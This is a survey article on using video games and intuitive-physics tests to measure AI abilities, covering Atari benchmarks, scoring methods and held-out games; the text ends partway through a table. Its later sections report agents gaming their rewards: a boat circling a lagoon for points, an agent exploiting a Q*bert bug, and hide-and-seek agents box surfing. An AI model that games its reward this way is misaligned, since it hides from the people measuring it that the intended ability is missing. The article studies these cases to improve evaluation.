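# Video games and intuitive-physics tests as measures of AI abilities

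## What games and physics tests are meant to measure

Researchers use video games and tests of everyday physics to measure what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. In a game, the system chooses moves and collects points. In a physics test, it moves simulated objects, or it watches a video and judges whether the event shown could happen. Researchers treat the resulting score as evidence of an ability such as planning or spatial memory.

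That reading can be wrong even in a very simple test. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) describes a simulated world in which food moves behind a wall. A barrier divides the space behind the wall into two sides, one with the food and the other with a hole. A system that remembers the food goes to the correct side, but one that has forgotten it and picks at random also does so about half the time, and then earns the same score.

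Repeating the test helps rule out lucky guessing, because a guesser will fail about half of a long series. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), a paper on a related simulated world, provides systems that act at random so that researchers can measure the score that chance alone produces. Repetition does not rule out other explanations. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward that rolls to the left behind a screen. A system with no idea that hidden things still exist might pass every time because going forward and turning left has worked before, while a system that does understand might fail because it takes a roundabout route and runs out of time. The same behaviour therefore fits several accounts of what produced it, a problem philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by behaviour.

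### Environments, agents and rewards

The simulated world of a test is its environment, and the system that acts in it is the agent. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the current picture on the screen, and chooses an action, such as pressing a key. The environment then moves to its next state and returns a new observation, usually with a reward, a number that may be positive or negative. An episode is one run of this loop from start to finish, such as a single game. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) treats the rules for giving rewards as part of the environment, so the same maze with two different scoring rules makes two environments.

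Many agents learn to play by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where a system learns from a large store of examples that include the right answers. Without such examples, a reinforcement learning agent tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. The agent has to divide its time between trying new actions and repeating those that have worked. Training reinforces any action that earns reward, such as turning left to get food, whether or not it uses the ability the test was designed to measure.

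Language models learn mainly from text and images, and they need a harness to play games. A harness is a program around the model that shows it the game, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a harness for their collection of games. It pauses the game after every second of play and gives the model a description of the game, recent screenshots, the model's earlier actions and a scratchpad that serves as its memory. The model replies with five lists of key presses, one for each fifth of the next second, and an updated scratchpad. Two minutes of game time take 120 such exchanges.

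Choices like these change what the test requires. A game that waits for the player no longer tests quick reactions. Schaul and his co-authors accepted pausing but preferred to let the game run while the agent deliberates, because this naturally penalizes slow agents. Ying and colleagues paused the game because their models cannot respond in real time. A score from such a set-up reflects both the model and the harness.

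### Measuring a task and measuring an ability

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, traces two styles of testing to two old definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky described AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. This definition leads to task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does a given task. John McCarthy described AI as making intelligent machines, which calls for ability-oriented evaluation, where the aim is to identify the general property that explains a system's success. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. The ability alone may not be enough for any one of those tasks. Driving a car, for example, takes spatial ability but also many other things.

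The usual task-oriented score is an average. Hernández-Orallo writes it as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where π is the system, M the set of problems, μ a single problem and R the result on that problem. E stands for the expected value, which allows for luck, and p(μ) is the weight or frequency of each problem in the test. The sum runs over all the problems in M.

The weight p causes much of the trouble in interpreting such scores. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes as its running example. If an agent solves every maze up to ten squares wide and fails on every larger one, it scores 80 per cent on a test where 80 of the 100 mazes are small, and the same agent scores 20 per cent if only 20 are. An ability-oriented report would give the limit of ten squares, which holds for both tests and lets a tester predict the result of a new one. Burden calls the two styles performance-oriented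 and capability-oriented, and concedes that the second is harder to carry out. The tester has to know which features make a maze difficult, and why.

A task demand is a measurable feature of a task that makes it harder for one ability. The number of objects to keep in mind is a demand on memory, and the time an object stays out of sight is a demand on understanding that it still exists. If an agent's success falls steadily as one demand rises while the others stay fixed, the tester has some evidence about the corresponding ability. Testers can add to this evidence with a control task, which matches the main task except that it does not need the ability in question. If the main task is to find hidden food, a suitable control leaves the food in plain view. An agent that fails there too probably has trouble with walking or seeing, so its failure on the main task is little evidence about its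 memory.

Some doubt that the two styles divide so cleanly. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, finds that real systems do not fall neatly into specialised and general, which complicates Hernández-Orallo's suggestion that specialised systems need only task-oriented tests. A tester who uses task scores by default may record isolated successes and miss whether the system copes with variation. Burden illustrates the same worry with the chess computer Deep Blue. If a program could beat the world champion and still lose to an amateur, it would be hard to say whether it was good at chess, even though chess is all it does.

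In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing systems, for language models and found that only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. They advise testers to measure only the chosen phenomenon, for example by testing the other skills a task requires separately and adjusting for them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes a score that seems to measure something other than what its test is meant to measure. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. A test that is valid for one kind of subject can also be invalid for another. Burden imagines a dog scoring zero on a written intelligence test,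 partly because it cannot read.

High scores can be just as misleading. An exploit is a way to score well through a flaw or regularity of the environment without having the ability being tested. Hernández-Orallo describes a program of fewer than 1,000 lines, written in 2003 by Sanghi and Dowe, that averaged about 96 over twelve IQ tests on which people average around 100. It contained routines for kinds of question its makers had seen beforehand, and they said it was not intelligent. Scoring rules can also allow exploits. Schaul and colleagues point out that dividing reward by thinking time favours a "hyperactive" agent that acts at random and extremely fast. If the test rewards improvement instead, an agent can score well by deliberately playing badly at first.

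A common defence is the held-out task, one that neither the system nor its developers saw during training. Professional IQ tests stay secret for this reason, and *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), an earlier paper on the simulated world with the random agents, announced a competition with completely hidden tasks. Held-out tasks work well against memorised answers but less well against a regularity that the training and test tasks share. If the food always rolls to the left, hidden test arenas will not expose an agent that always turns left unless the tester also varies the direction.

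### Two ways to test intuitive physics

Intuitive physics, also called naive physics, is the set of everyday expectations people have about objects, such as that they fall when unsupported and do not pass through each other. People can have these expectations without learning any formal physics. One such expectation is object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Burden and colleagues call it a key component of physical common sense, because it helps an animal predict its surroundings and act on them.

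Testers can look for these expectations by showing the system a video of an event and asking, directly or indirectly, whether the event is possible. The indirect method, called violation of expectation, comes from research on infants, who cannot answer questions. It compares a subject's surprise at a possible event with its surprise at a matched impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. For an AI model, researchers calculate surprise from how far the video departs from what the model predicted. The videos need to be closely matched because if the impossible ones contain more sudden changes in the picture, a system can tell the two kinds apart with no notion of an object.

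The alternative is to make the system act by giving it a goal it can reach only by using the physics of the environment. In one *Articulated Animal AI* test, food lies beyond a trench, which the agent can cross by pushing over a plank and walking on it. At higher levels, the trench is wider and there are walls beside the plank, so the agent must choose the object that will work as a bridge.

Tests that only require watching don't involve walking or steering, so a clumsy system with accurate expectations can still do well. These tests don't show whether the system can use those expectations to do anything. Tests that require acting do measure this, but the results also depend on everything else the agent must do to reach the food. An agent may also learn by trial and error that pushing planks leads to food, without understanding why a plank holds its weight. Passing one kind of test is therefore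 weak evidence that a system would pass the other.

### The case for games

Schaul and colleagues made the general case for testing AI with games in 2011, mostly on practical grounds. Games are cheap, and many are free. They also run fast. For example, a version of Super Mario Bros then used in competitions could run a couple of hundred games per second. The score provides a ready-made reward, so no human judge has to mark the result. Designers want people to learn a game while playing it, so difficulty usually rises gradually, and a weak agent can make some progress while a strong one still has room to improve. People can also understand and play games, which gives a natural standard of comparison. Schaul and colleagues judged that physical robots fall short on cost, speed and ready-made rewards, among other things.

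Plaat adds that the rules of a game determine which actions are possible and when the game is over, unlike in preparing a meal or falling in love. He cites the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod, who in 1965 called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that biologists study because it breeds quickly. AI researchers hoped to learn about intelligence in general by studying chess, much as biologists hope to learn about living things in general by studying the fly.

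Ying and colleagues argue that people invent games as miniatures of real activities, partly to prepare themselves for the world, so all the games people could devise and enjoy would together cover nearly every human skill. Because this argument is about all such games taken together, it lends little support to using any single game as a measure of AI abilities.

Schaul and colleagues also made clear that a single game does not test general intelligence. By their account, progress in chess did not yield the methods for real-world problems that researchers had once expected. Plaat suggests that people keep making the mistake of relying on one game because, when a machine wins at something that takes a very clever person, they assume it will do well elsewhere, as a person would.

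What Schaul and colleagues proposed was a test on a broad selection of unseen games. They started from a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. No general procedure can compute K, so the formula can't serve as a practical test. Schaul and colleagues therefore limited the environments to games written in a special description language, and replaced K with the length of the game's description plus the logarithm of its running time. A tester can then draw games at random according to their weights and average the results. The estimate becomes more accurate as more games are added.

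### Too simple, too complex, and unsorted

Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017) argued in *CommAI* that games such as Go and StarCraft are too simple to test general AI, because attention shifts from general skills to strategies that work in only one game. They argued that the games are also too complex, because an agent must first process raw input and adapt to the game's peculiar dynamics, which takes heavy computing and specialist knowledge. As an alternative, they built an environment that exchanges a single bit with the learner at each step and sets small problems about strings of letters, with instructions in simplified English.

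Schaul and colleagues had largely conceded that games are simple before the objection was raised. The opposite objection, that games are too complex, has weakened in one respect, because games are now easier to use as tests, at least for those who test ready-made models. The models that Ying and colleagues used accept screenshots by default. The objection still holds as a point about measurement, since an agent that loses a visually crowded game may have planned well but misread the screen. The bit-by-bit alternative avoids that confusion, but it makes comparison with people harder, because people do not normally deal with the world one bit at a time.

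Baroni and colleagues also doubted that adding more games would help. They wrote that pooling existing programs makes "a ragtag collection of benchmarks" with no clear common goal. Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues (2017) returned to this worry in *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos*, after many new platforms had appeared, including OpenAI's Universe, which offered 1,000 environments at once. They welcomed the variety but warned that it "may misdirect the field" without structure. No clear criteria decided which tasks belonged in the collection or how much each should count, so researchers who try to raise their average score are optimizing for an arbitrary mix of tasks.

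Their objection concerns the weight p in the formula for an average score. They argue that success across "all tasks" is meaningless until somebody specifies how often each task should occur. Legg and Hutter give more weight to tasks with short descriptions. Hernández-Orallo would weight tasks by difficulty, measured by the complexity of the simplest solution. Ying and colleagues, who now include Hernández-Orallo, would weight games by how likely people are to create them and pass them on. They also rate how much each of their own games demands abilities such as memory and planning. These weightings can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. For example, an agent that masters many puzzles with short descriptions may score higher than another agent under Legg and Hutter's weighting but lower under Ying and colleagues', which gives popular games the most weight.

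## Atari games: a benchmark made from existing games

The most widely used collection of test games in reinforcement learning consists of commercial games written for the Atari 2600, a home console that went on sale in 1977. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) presented a program that lets software play them. They wanted to test general competence, and argued that the games for such a test should vary widely, resemble situations an agent might face in practice, and be made by someone with no stake in the result. A researcher who designs a test may unintentionally shape it around a favoured method, but the Atari programmers had no such method in mind. The drawback is that they also did not design the games to isolate memory, planning or any other ability.

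### Pixels in, joystick moves out

The Arcade Learning Environment runs the original games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console on a modern computer. The agent's observation is the picture on the screen, a grid of 160 by 210 coloured pixels. Its action is one of 18 joystick inputs, made up of nine stick positions, each with or without the fire button. The reward is usually the change in the game's score since the previous frame. An episode ends when the game ends or a time limit runs out. Every game uses this interface, so a researcher can try one agent on dozens of games without rewriting it. The emulator can run 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the speed of the console.

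Bellemare and colleagues also proposed that researchers tune their method on a few training games and then run it once on games they had not used. They tuned their own agents on five games and tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from a list of suitable titles. One method, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the training games but much worse on the new ones.

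The early learning agents beat simple baselines, such as acting at random or repeating a single action, on 40 of 55 games. In Tennis, doing nothing worked best, because a player who never serves never loses a point. Scores also depended heavily on whether the agent could look ahead. The emulator can save and restore a game, so a search program can try out moves in a perfect copy of the game before choosing one. In Asterix, the best learning agent averaged 987 points, while a search program that took about 15 seconds per move averaged 290,700.

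### What "human level" means

Raw points do not compare across games. A perfect score in Boxing is 100, while the record for Video Pinball is over 89 million. Researchers therefore use the human-normalised score, which rescales an agent's result against human play on the same game:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

An agent that does no better than random play gets 0, and one that matches the human player gets 1, or 100 per cent.

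An agent's human-normalised score depends on which human it is compared with. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) list these scores for Space Invaders: about 136 points for random play, 1,669 for the usual human baseline, 7,385 for their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, and 621,535 for the world record. Against the usual baseline, the agent's normalised score is (7,385 − 136) / (1,669 − 136), or 473 per cent, which looks clearly superhuman. Replacing the baseline with the world record lowers it to (7,385 − 136) / (621,535 − 136), or 1.2 per cent. Over the 58 games that had a recorded world record, the agent's median score by this second measure was 3.1 per cent.

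Researchers describe the baseline player differently. Toromanoff and colleagues call the usual baseline a beginner's, while later researchers call it expert because professional game testers set the scores. Bellemare and colleagues asked a beginner who had never played the console to try a few games. This person averaged 156 points at Seaquest, where the usual baseline is 42,055 and the record is 999,999.

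Comparisons with world records also depend on how long the games last. People set the records over several hours of play, whereas researchers have commonly stopped the agent's game after 5 or 30 minutes. In an easy game such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score mostly reflects the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, and the agent Rainbow-IQN then beat the record on four games. On three of them it was still playing after 100 hours, so part of its success came from being able to play without tiring.

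### From deep Q-networks to all 57 games

The agent that made Atari popular with AI researchers was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the company DeepMind developed. It is a neural network that takes in the last few frames and estimates, for each joystick input, the total future reward that would follow. The agent usually picks the input with the highest estimate. After each move, training pushes the estimate q(s, a) for action a in situation s towards

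r + γ · max q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In this way, knowledge of a reward gradually spreads back to the moves that led to it.

According to Plaat, the first version of DQN, in 2013, learned seven games. It beat an expert human player at Breakout, Enduro and Pong but fell far short at Seaquest, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The 2015 version exceeded human level on 29 of 49 games. It used the same design and settings for every game but trained from scratch on each one. Only the learning method was general, since a network trained on Pong could not play Breakout.

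Five years later, *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to pass the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. Earlier leading agents had passed it on 51 or 52 and often learned nothing on the others. Some of the remaining games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, may require hundreds of actions before the first reward, so an agent has to explore with no reward to guide it. In Skiing, the player steers downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The game is difficult because the only reward comes at the end of the run.

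Agent57 receives an extra internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It trains 32 versions of its strategy, which differ in how much they explore and how heavily they discount distant rewards. Before each episode, a controller chooses a version, favouring those that have recently scored well. Agent57 passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, which is about 41 years of play at the console's normal speed. The comparison with people doesn't account for how much more the agent practised. A later agent, MEME, needed far less practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MEME averaged 364,492 points at Asteroids after 1 billion frames, against 105,058 for Agent57 after 90 billion, though Agent57 still scored much higher at Beam Rider.

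An agent can have the best average score without passing the baseline in every game. MuZero, another DeepMind agent, had a higher mean human-normalised score than Agent57, 5,662 per cent against 4,766. It reached 27,469 per cent at Beam Rider but did no better than random play at Venture. Badia and colleagues therefore report a capped score as well, which counts anything above 100 per cent as 100. Agent57's capped score is 100 and MuZero's is 89.9. The cap prevents a few very high scores from hiding complete failures, but it also hides how far an agent remains from the best human play. At Asteroids, for example, Agent57 scored 105,058 points, which is about 220 per cent of the usual baseline but about 1 per cent of the world record.

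### Replaying a memorised game

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. In the original version of the Arcade Learning Environment, almost every game starts in the same state each time, and the same inputs always lead to the same outcome. An agent can therefore find a good sequence of moves by trial and error and repeat it without using the screen image.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested a program called the Brute. It records the sequences of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. It treats every history of moves as a separate situation, so nothing it learns carries over to a similar-looking screen. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

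Their remedy is called sticky actions. At each frame, the environment carries out the agent's chosen action with probability 0.75, and otherwise repeats the previous action. A memorised sequence of actions soon stops matching what is happening in the game, while an agent that reacts to the screen can adjust. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Brute, repeatable game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, repeatable game | DQN, sticky actions |
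|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in the repeatable versions of Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, DQN outscored the Brute and its own scores barely changed, which suggests that sticky actions removed the exploit without making the games much harder.

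Researchers had already tried other remedies. Some made the agent wait for a random number of frames at the start. The game stays fully repeatable after that, though, and Machado and colleagues found that programs like the Brute still did well. Others occasionally replaced the agent's action with a random one, which can be unfair in a game such as Q\*bert, where a single wrong hop can send the player off the edge of a pyramid.

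Rules like these can affect scores nearly as much as the choice of algorithm. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, a successor to DQN, with sticky actions and the other recommended settings, its median score on the world-record scale fell from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent. That drop is nearly as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow when both were trained under the same rules.

### Reward loops and the Q\*bert bug

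An agent that reacts to the screen can still score points in ways the game's designers did not intend. In Bank Heist, Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent collected the same bonus again and again, because the bonus reappeared whenever the agent changed level. An agent in a boat-racing game repeated a similar loop. In Bowling, the agent learned to avoid strikes because of how it was trained. Many agents are trained with every positive reward counted as 1, whatever its size, to put different games on a common scale. Knocking pins down one at a time then earns more than a strike.

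*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained agents with a simple form of artificial evolution. The method makes 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, lets each play, and combines the 50 best into the starting point for the next round. It uses only the final score, without working out which moves were good. The paper trained three agents on each of eight games. At Q\*bert, two of the three averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 test games, while the third averaged 263,242 because it had found a bug in the game.

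That average gives a human-normalised score of about 1,980 per cent, based on the random and human scores that Toromanoff and colleagues list. A reader can't tell from this score alone whether the agent exploited the bug or played extremely well. The spread of the results provides a clue, since the standard deviation was 433,050, well above the average. The agent scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, and a few enormous scores raised the average.

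Chrabaszcz and colleagues started each game with a random wait of up to 30 frames. Machado and colleagues had warned that agents can still exploit bugs that depend on a perfectly timed sequence of moves despite this precaution, citing Q\*bert as an example. Sticky actions make such timing harder, but they would not stop an agent from exploiting a bug that needs no precise timing.

Faults in the emulator can also lower a score. In Asterix, the counter rolls over at one million points and the agent receives a reward of minus one million. Toromanoff and colleagues had an agent that played almost perfectly, but its recorded scores varied between zero and one million, so a weaker agent could have scored higher.

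### Changing the game after training

A tester can learn more about what an agent relies on by changing the game and having the agent play again without further training. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) did this with Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Agents trained on the standard game then played versions with the paddle in a different position, an extra wall in the middle, or other changes. The way objects moved and the sources of reward stayed the same.

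"Schema Networks" compares A3C, a well-known deep reinforcement learning agent, with the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and plans backwards from the reward. The Schema Network handled new versions of Breakout without retraining and transferred what it had learned better than A3C. However, a separate vision system found and tracked the objects for it, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from reasoning about causes and how much from starting with objects instead of pixels.

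An agent's failure on an altered game is hard to interpret if the change also made the game harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrated on changes that should make a game easier for people, or at least no harder. The games' source code is not public, so their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's 128 bytes of memory while a game runs. It offers more than 224 variations on 33 games.

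In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height by watching the opponent. In the altered version, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is heading towards the agent. This should not affect a player who watches the ball, but DQN's average score fell from 19, close to the maximum of 21, to −15.

The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, with sticky actions, and played 30 test games on each version. For comparison, about 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and an altered version for 15 more. The table gives results for DQN and two later agents, PPO and IMPALA, with the score on the original game first.

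| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: the player's figure is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks lie still and in line | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

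People improved on 13 of the 15 games in the human study, but did slightly worse at Bank Heist and clearly worse at Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, which held up best of the agents that learn from pixels, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. At Amidar, people's average rose from 115 to 360 points while DQN's fell from 867 to 71, so the original scores alone would have made DQN look like a much better player.

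Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results show that large drops occur but not how often an arbitrary simplification would cause one. Some changes helped some agents a lot, as the Star Gunner row shows. IMPALA also stayed above the human baseline on average across the wider set of variations.

If an agent does worse on an easier version of a game, its original score is still accurate but is weaker evidence of an ability. An agent that could play Pong by judging the path of the ball should still be able to do so when the opponent stands still. If it fails, that suggests its original score depended at least partly on the opponent's movements.

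The cause of a drop varies from game to game, and Blüml and colleagues are too quick to attribute them all to shortcuts. The network may not recognise a boxer who has been turned red, but that is a failure of vision and leaves open whether it learned sensible tactics. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels were largely unaffected by changes of colour, though they still scored much lower after many changes to gameplay. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother trying to reach her child, but punching monkeys also earns points. Agents that had learned to fight scored almost nothing once the monkeys were removed, which shows that they had learned what the score rewarded, and that this was fighting rather than rescuing the child.

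People also start with an advantage, since they already know about ladders, balls and enemies from a lifetime of experience outside the game, and this helps them adapt in minutes. The comparison still matters to anyone who treats a human-level score as evidence of human-like understanding, because that assumes the agent would adapt as a person does.

### General Video Game AI: games the developer has not seen

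Altered games test whether a trained agent can cope with change, but they do not stop developers from adjusting the learning method itself to suit the Atari collection. Bellemare and colleagues separated training games from test games to prevent this. Machado and colleagues found that researchers followed this split inconsistently. Some chose their settings using all the games, and others tuned them for each game separately.

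Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, saw a basic limit in the Atari benchmark because there are only so many Atari games, and everybody knows them. He had seen a similar problem in competitions built on a single game. In a car-racing contest, early entries used neural networks that learned to keep the car on the track. Later and better entries steered with hand-written rules and used learning only for the shape of the track. The cars improved through clever engineering for one problem, which did little to advance AI in general.

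Togelius and his colleagues designed the General Video Game AI competition in response. Developers submit a program to a server, which runs it on ten games that only the organisers have seen. The organisers then release those games for practice and write new ones for the next round. By 2016 there were about 60 practice games and 20 unseen ones.

New games take little work to write because the organisers use the Video Game Description Language, a compact notation for two-dimensional arcade games. Each game consists of small moving figures and rules for what happens when they meet. This implements much of what Schaul and colleagues proposed in 2011, although the organisers choose the games by hand rather than drawing them at random from all possible descriptions.

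The hidden games share a style with the practice games. Many of them resemble Pac-Man, Space Invaders or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and a method can do well on games in that style without being general. Programs that simulate many sequences of moves before choosing one have done very well in the competition, so a high score is better evidence of planning ahead than of learning to read a screen. Togelius accepted that there would not be enough hand-written games, and hoped that software would eventually generate them.

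### Atari in 2025 and 2026

*JAXtari* (2026) calls Atari the most widely used benchmark in reinforcement learning, but "far from being solved" because trained agents are brittle. The project rewrites the games from scratch so that they run on the fast chips used for training and researchers can edit the rules directly instead of overwriting the console's memory. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Atari as a bridge between toy grid worlds and real robots, and notes that researchers now evaluate agents more carefully than they did at first.

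Much current work extends the collection. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) lists versions that hide part of the screen, supply a list of objects, or add more players, as well as subsets of five or ten games chosen to represent the full suite. It recommends extending a familiar benchmark rather than building a new one for each ability, because new benchmarks are prone to experimenter's bias. Extending a benchmark doesn't entirely remove that bias, since researchers still choose what to change.

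Researchers have also begun to test models on the games without first training them on those games by reinforcement learning. *AtariBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, on 20 fast-paced games through a standard harness. The game pauses while the model generates its reply, which can contain several actions. The pause matters in a game such as Assault, where an enemy shot can reach the player about a fifth of a second after it appears. DQN is also trained at length on each game before its test, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of vision-language models.

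## A boat race, hide-and-seek and CoinRun: high scores without the intended ability

Researchers have recorded exploits in many environments besides Q\*bert, where an Atari agent benefited from a bug. Three well-known cases had different causes. In the boat race CoastRunners, the agent was rewarded for points instead of for winning. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the physics allowed moves that the designers had not intended. In CoinRun, two different goals earned the same reward on every training level.

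### CoastRunners: points in place of winning

CoastRunners is a computer game in which the player races a boat around a course against other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that the company trained on the game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well a player raced, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

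The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was still about 20 per cent higher than human players'.

The agent had learned to steer in a circle and to time its return, but a reader who saw only its scores would have concluded that it raced better than people do. Either watching an episode or recording whether the boat ever crosses the finish line is enough to reveal the mistake.

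DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards help an agent learn when the final goal is too distant to find by trial and error, but they can also change which behaviour earns the most. One form avoids this problem. The designer gives every situation s a value Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and pays the agent only for changes in that value:

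F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. Under this formula, a boat that circles back to its starting point gains nothing overall, because it loses on the way back what it earned on the way out. A fixed reward for each target involves no such loss, so circling can earn more than racing. The points in CoastRunners came with the game, so the researchers were using a shaping reward they hadn't designed.

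OpenAI suggested several remedies. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race, or a person could rate some of its episodes. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer that races usually reward finishing. But OpenAI warned that an agent that has played many games with a small penalty for driving off the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as unimportant where the stakes are higher.

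Researchers sometimes knowingly use a flawed score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, most of them from the researchers involved. It also discusses NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for this alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

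### Hide-and-seek: flaws in the simulated physics

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders receive a reward of 1 if the seekers can see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40 per cent, the seekers cannot move and neither team receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents can move around, grab objects, and lock them in place so the other team cannot move them. They receive no direct reward for using objects.

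The agents trained by playing against each other, so each team's progress made the game harder for the other. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in by moving a ramp against the shelter. Ten million episodes later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building their shelters. Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there.

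A trick called box surfing appeared later, after about 380 million episodes in total. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves. In this environment, an agent's movement action applies a force to its own body whether or not it is touching the ground, and an object in its grip moves with it. The seeker can therefore ride the box across the arena and jump into the shelter. A real person could not move a box this way, because there would be nothing outside the box to push against.

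The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well as the ramps before building their shelter. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. The hiders' reward still kept falling, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock everything.

The agents found other flaws too. According to the technology publisher Packt, which reported OpenAI's list of them, seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Dharna and colleagues explain that hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent them through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Hiders also learned to pick up an object and run away behind it forever. Dharna and colleagues write that this made the hiders unbeatable in early versions of the arena, while Packt reports that it happened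 only in rare cases.

Baker and colleagues stopped the endless running by adding walls and a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area. They counted box surfing as one of six stages of increasingly sophisticated strategy, but also listed it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent.

Reward alone was a poor measure of any ability in hide-and-seek, because one team's gain is the other's loss, so both teams can improve while their average rewards stay the same. The agents' behaviour looked like evidence of tool use and physical understanding, so Baker and colleagues separately tested some of the abilities it seemed to involve. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had previously trained only to reach unfamiliar situations.

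| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of earlier hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right behind a wall, and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than earlier training in exploration |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Work out the order in which four boxes will lock | Slightly better than both |
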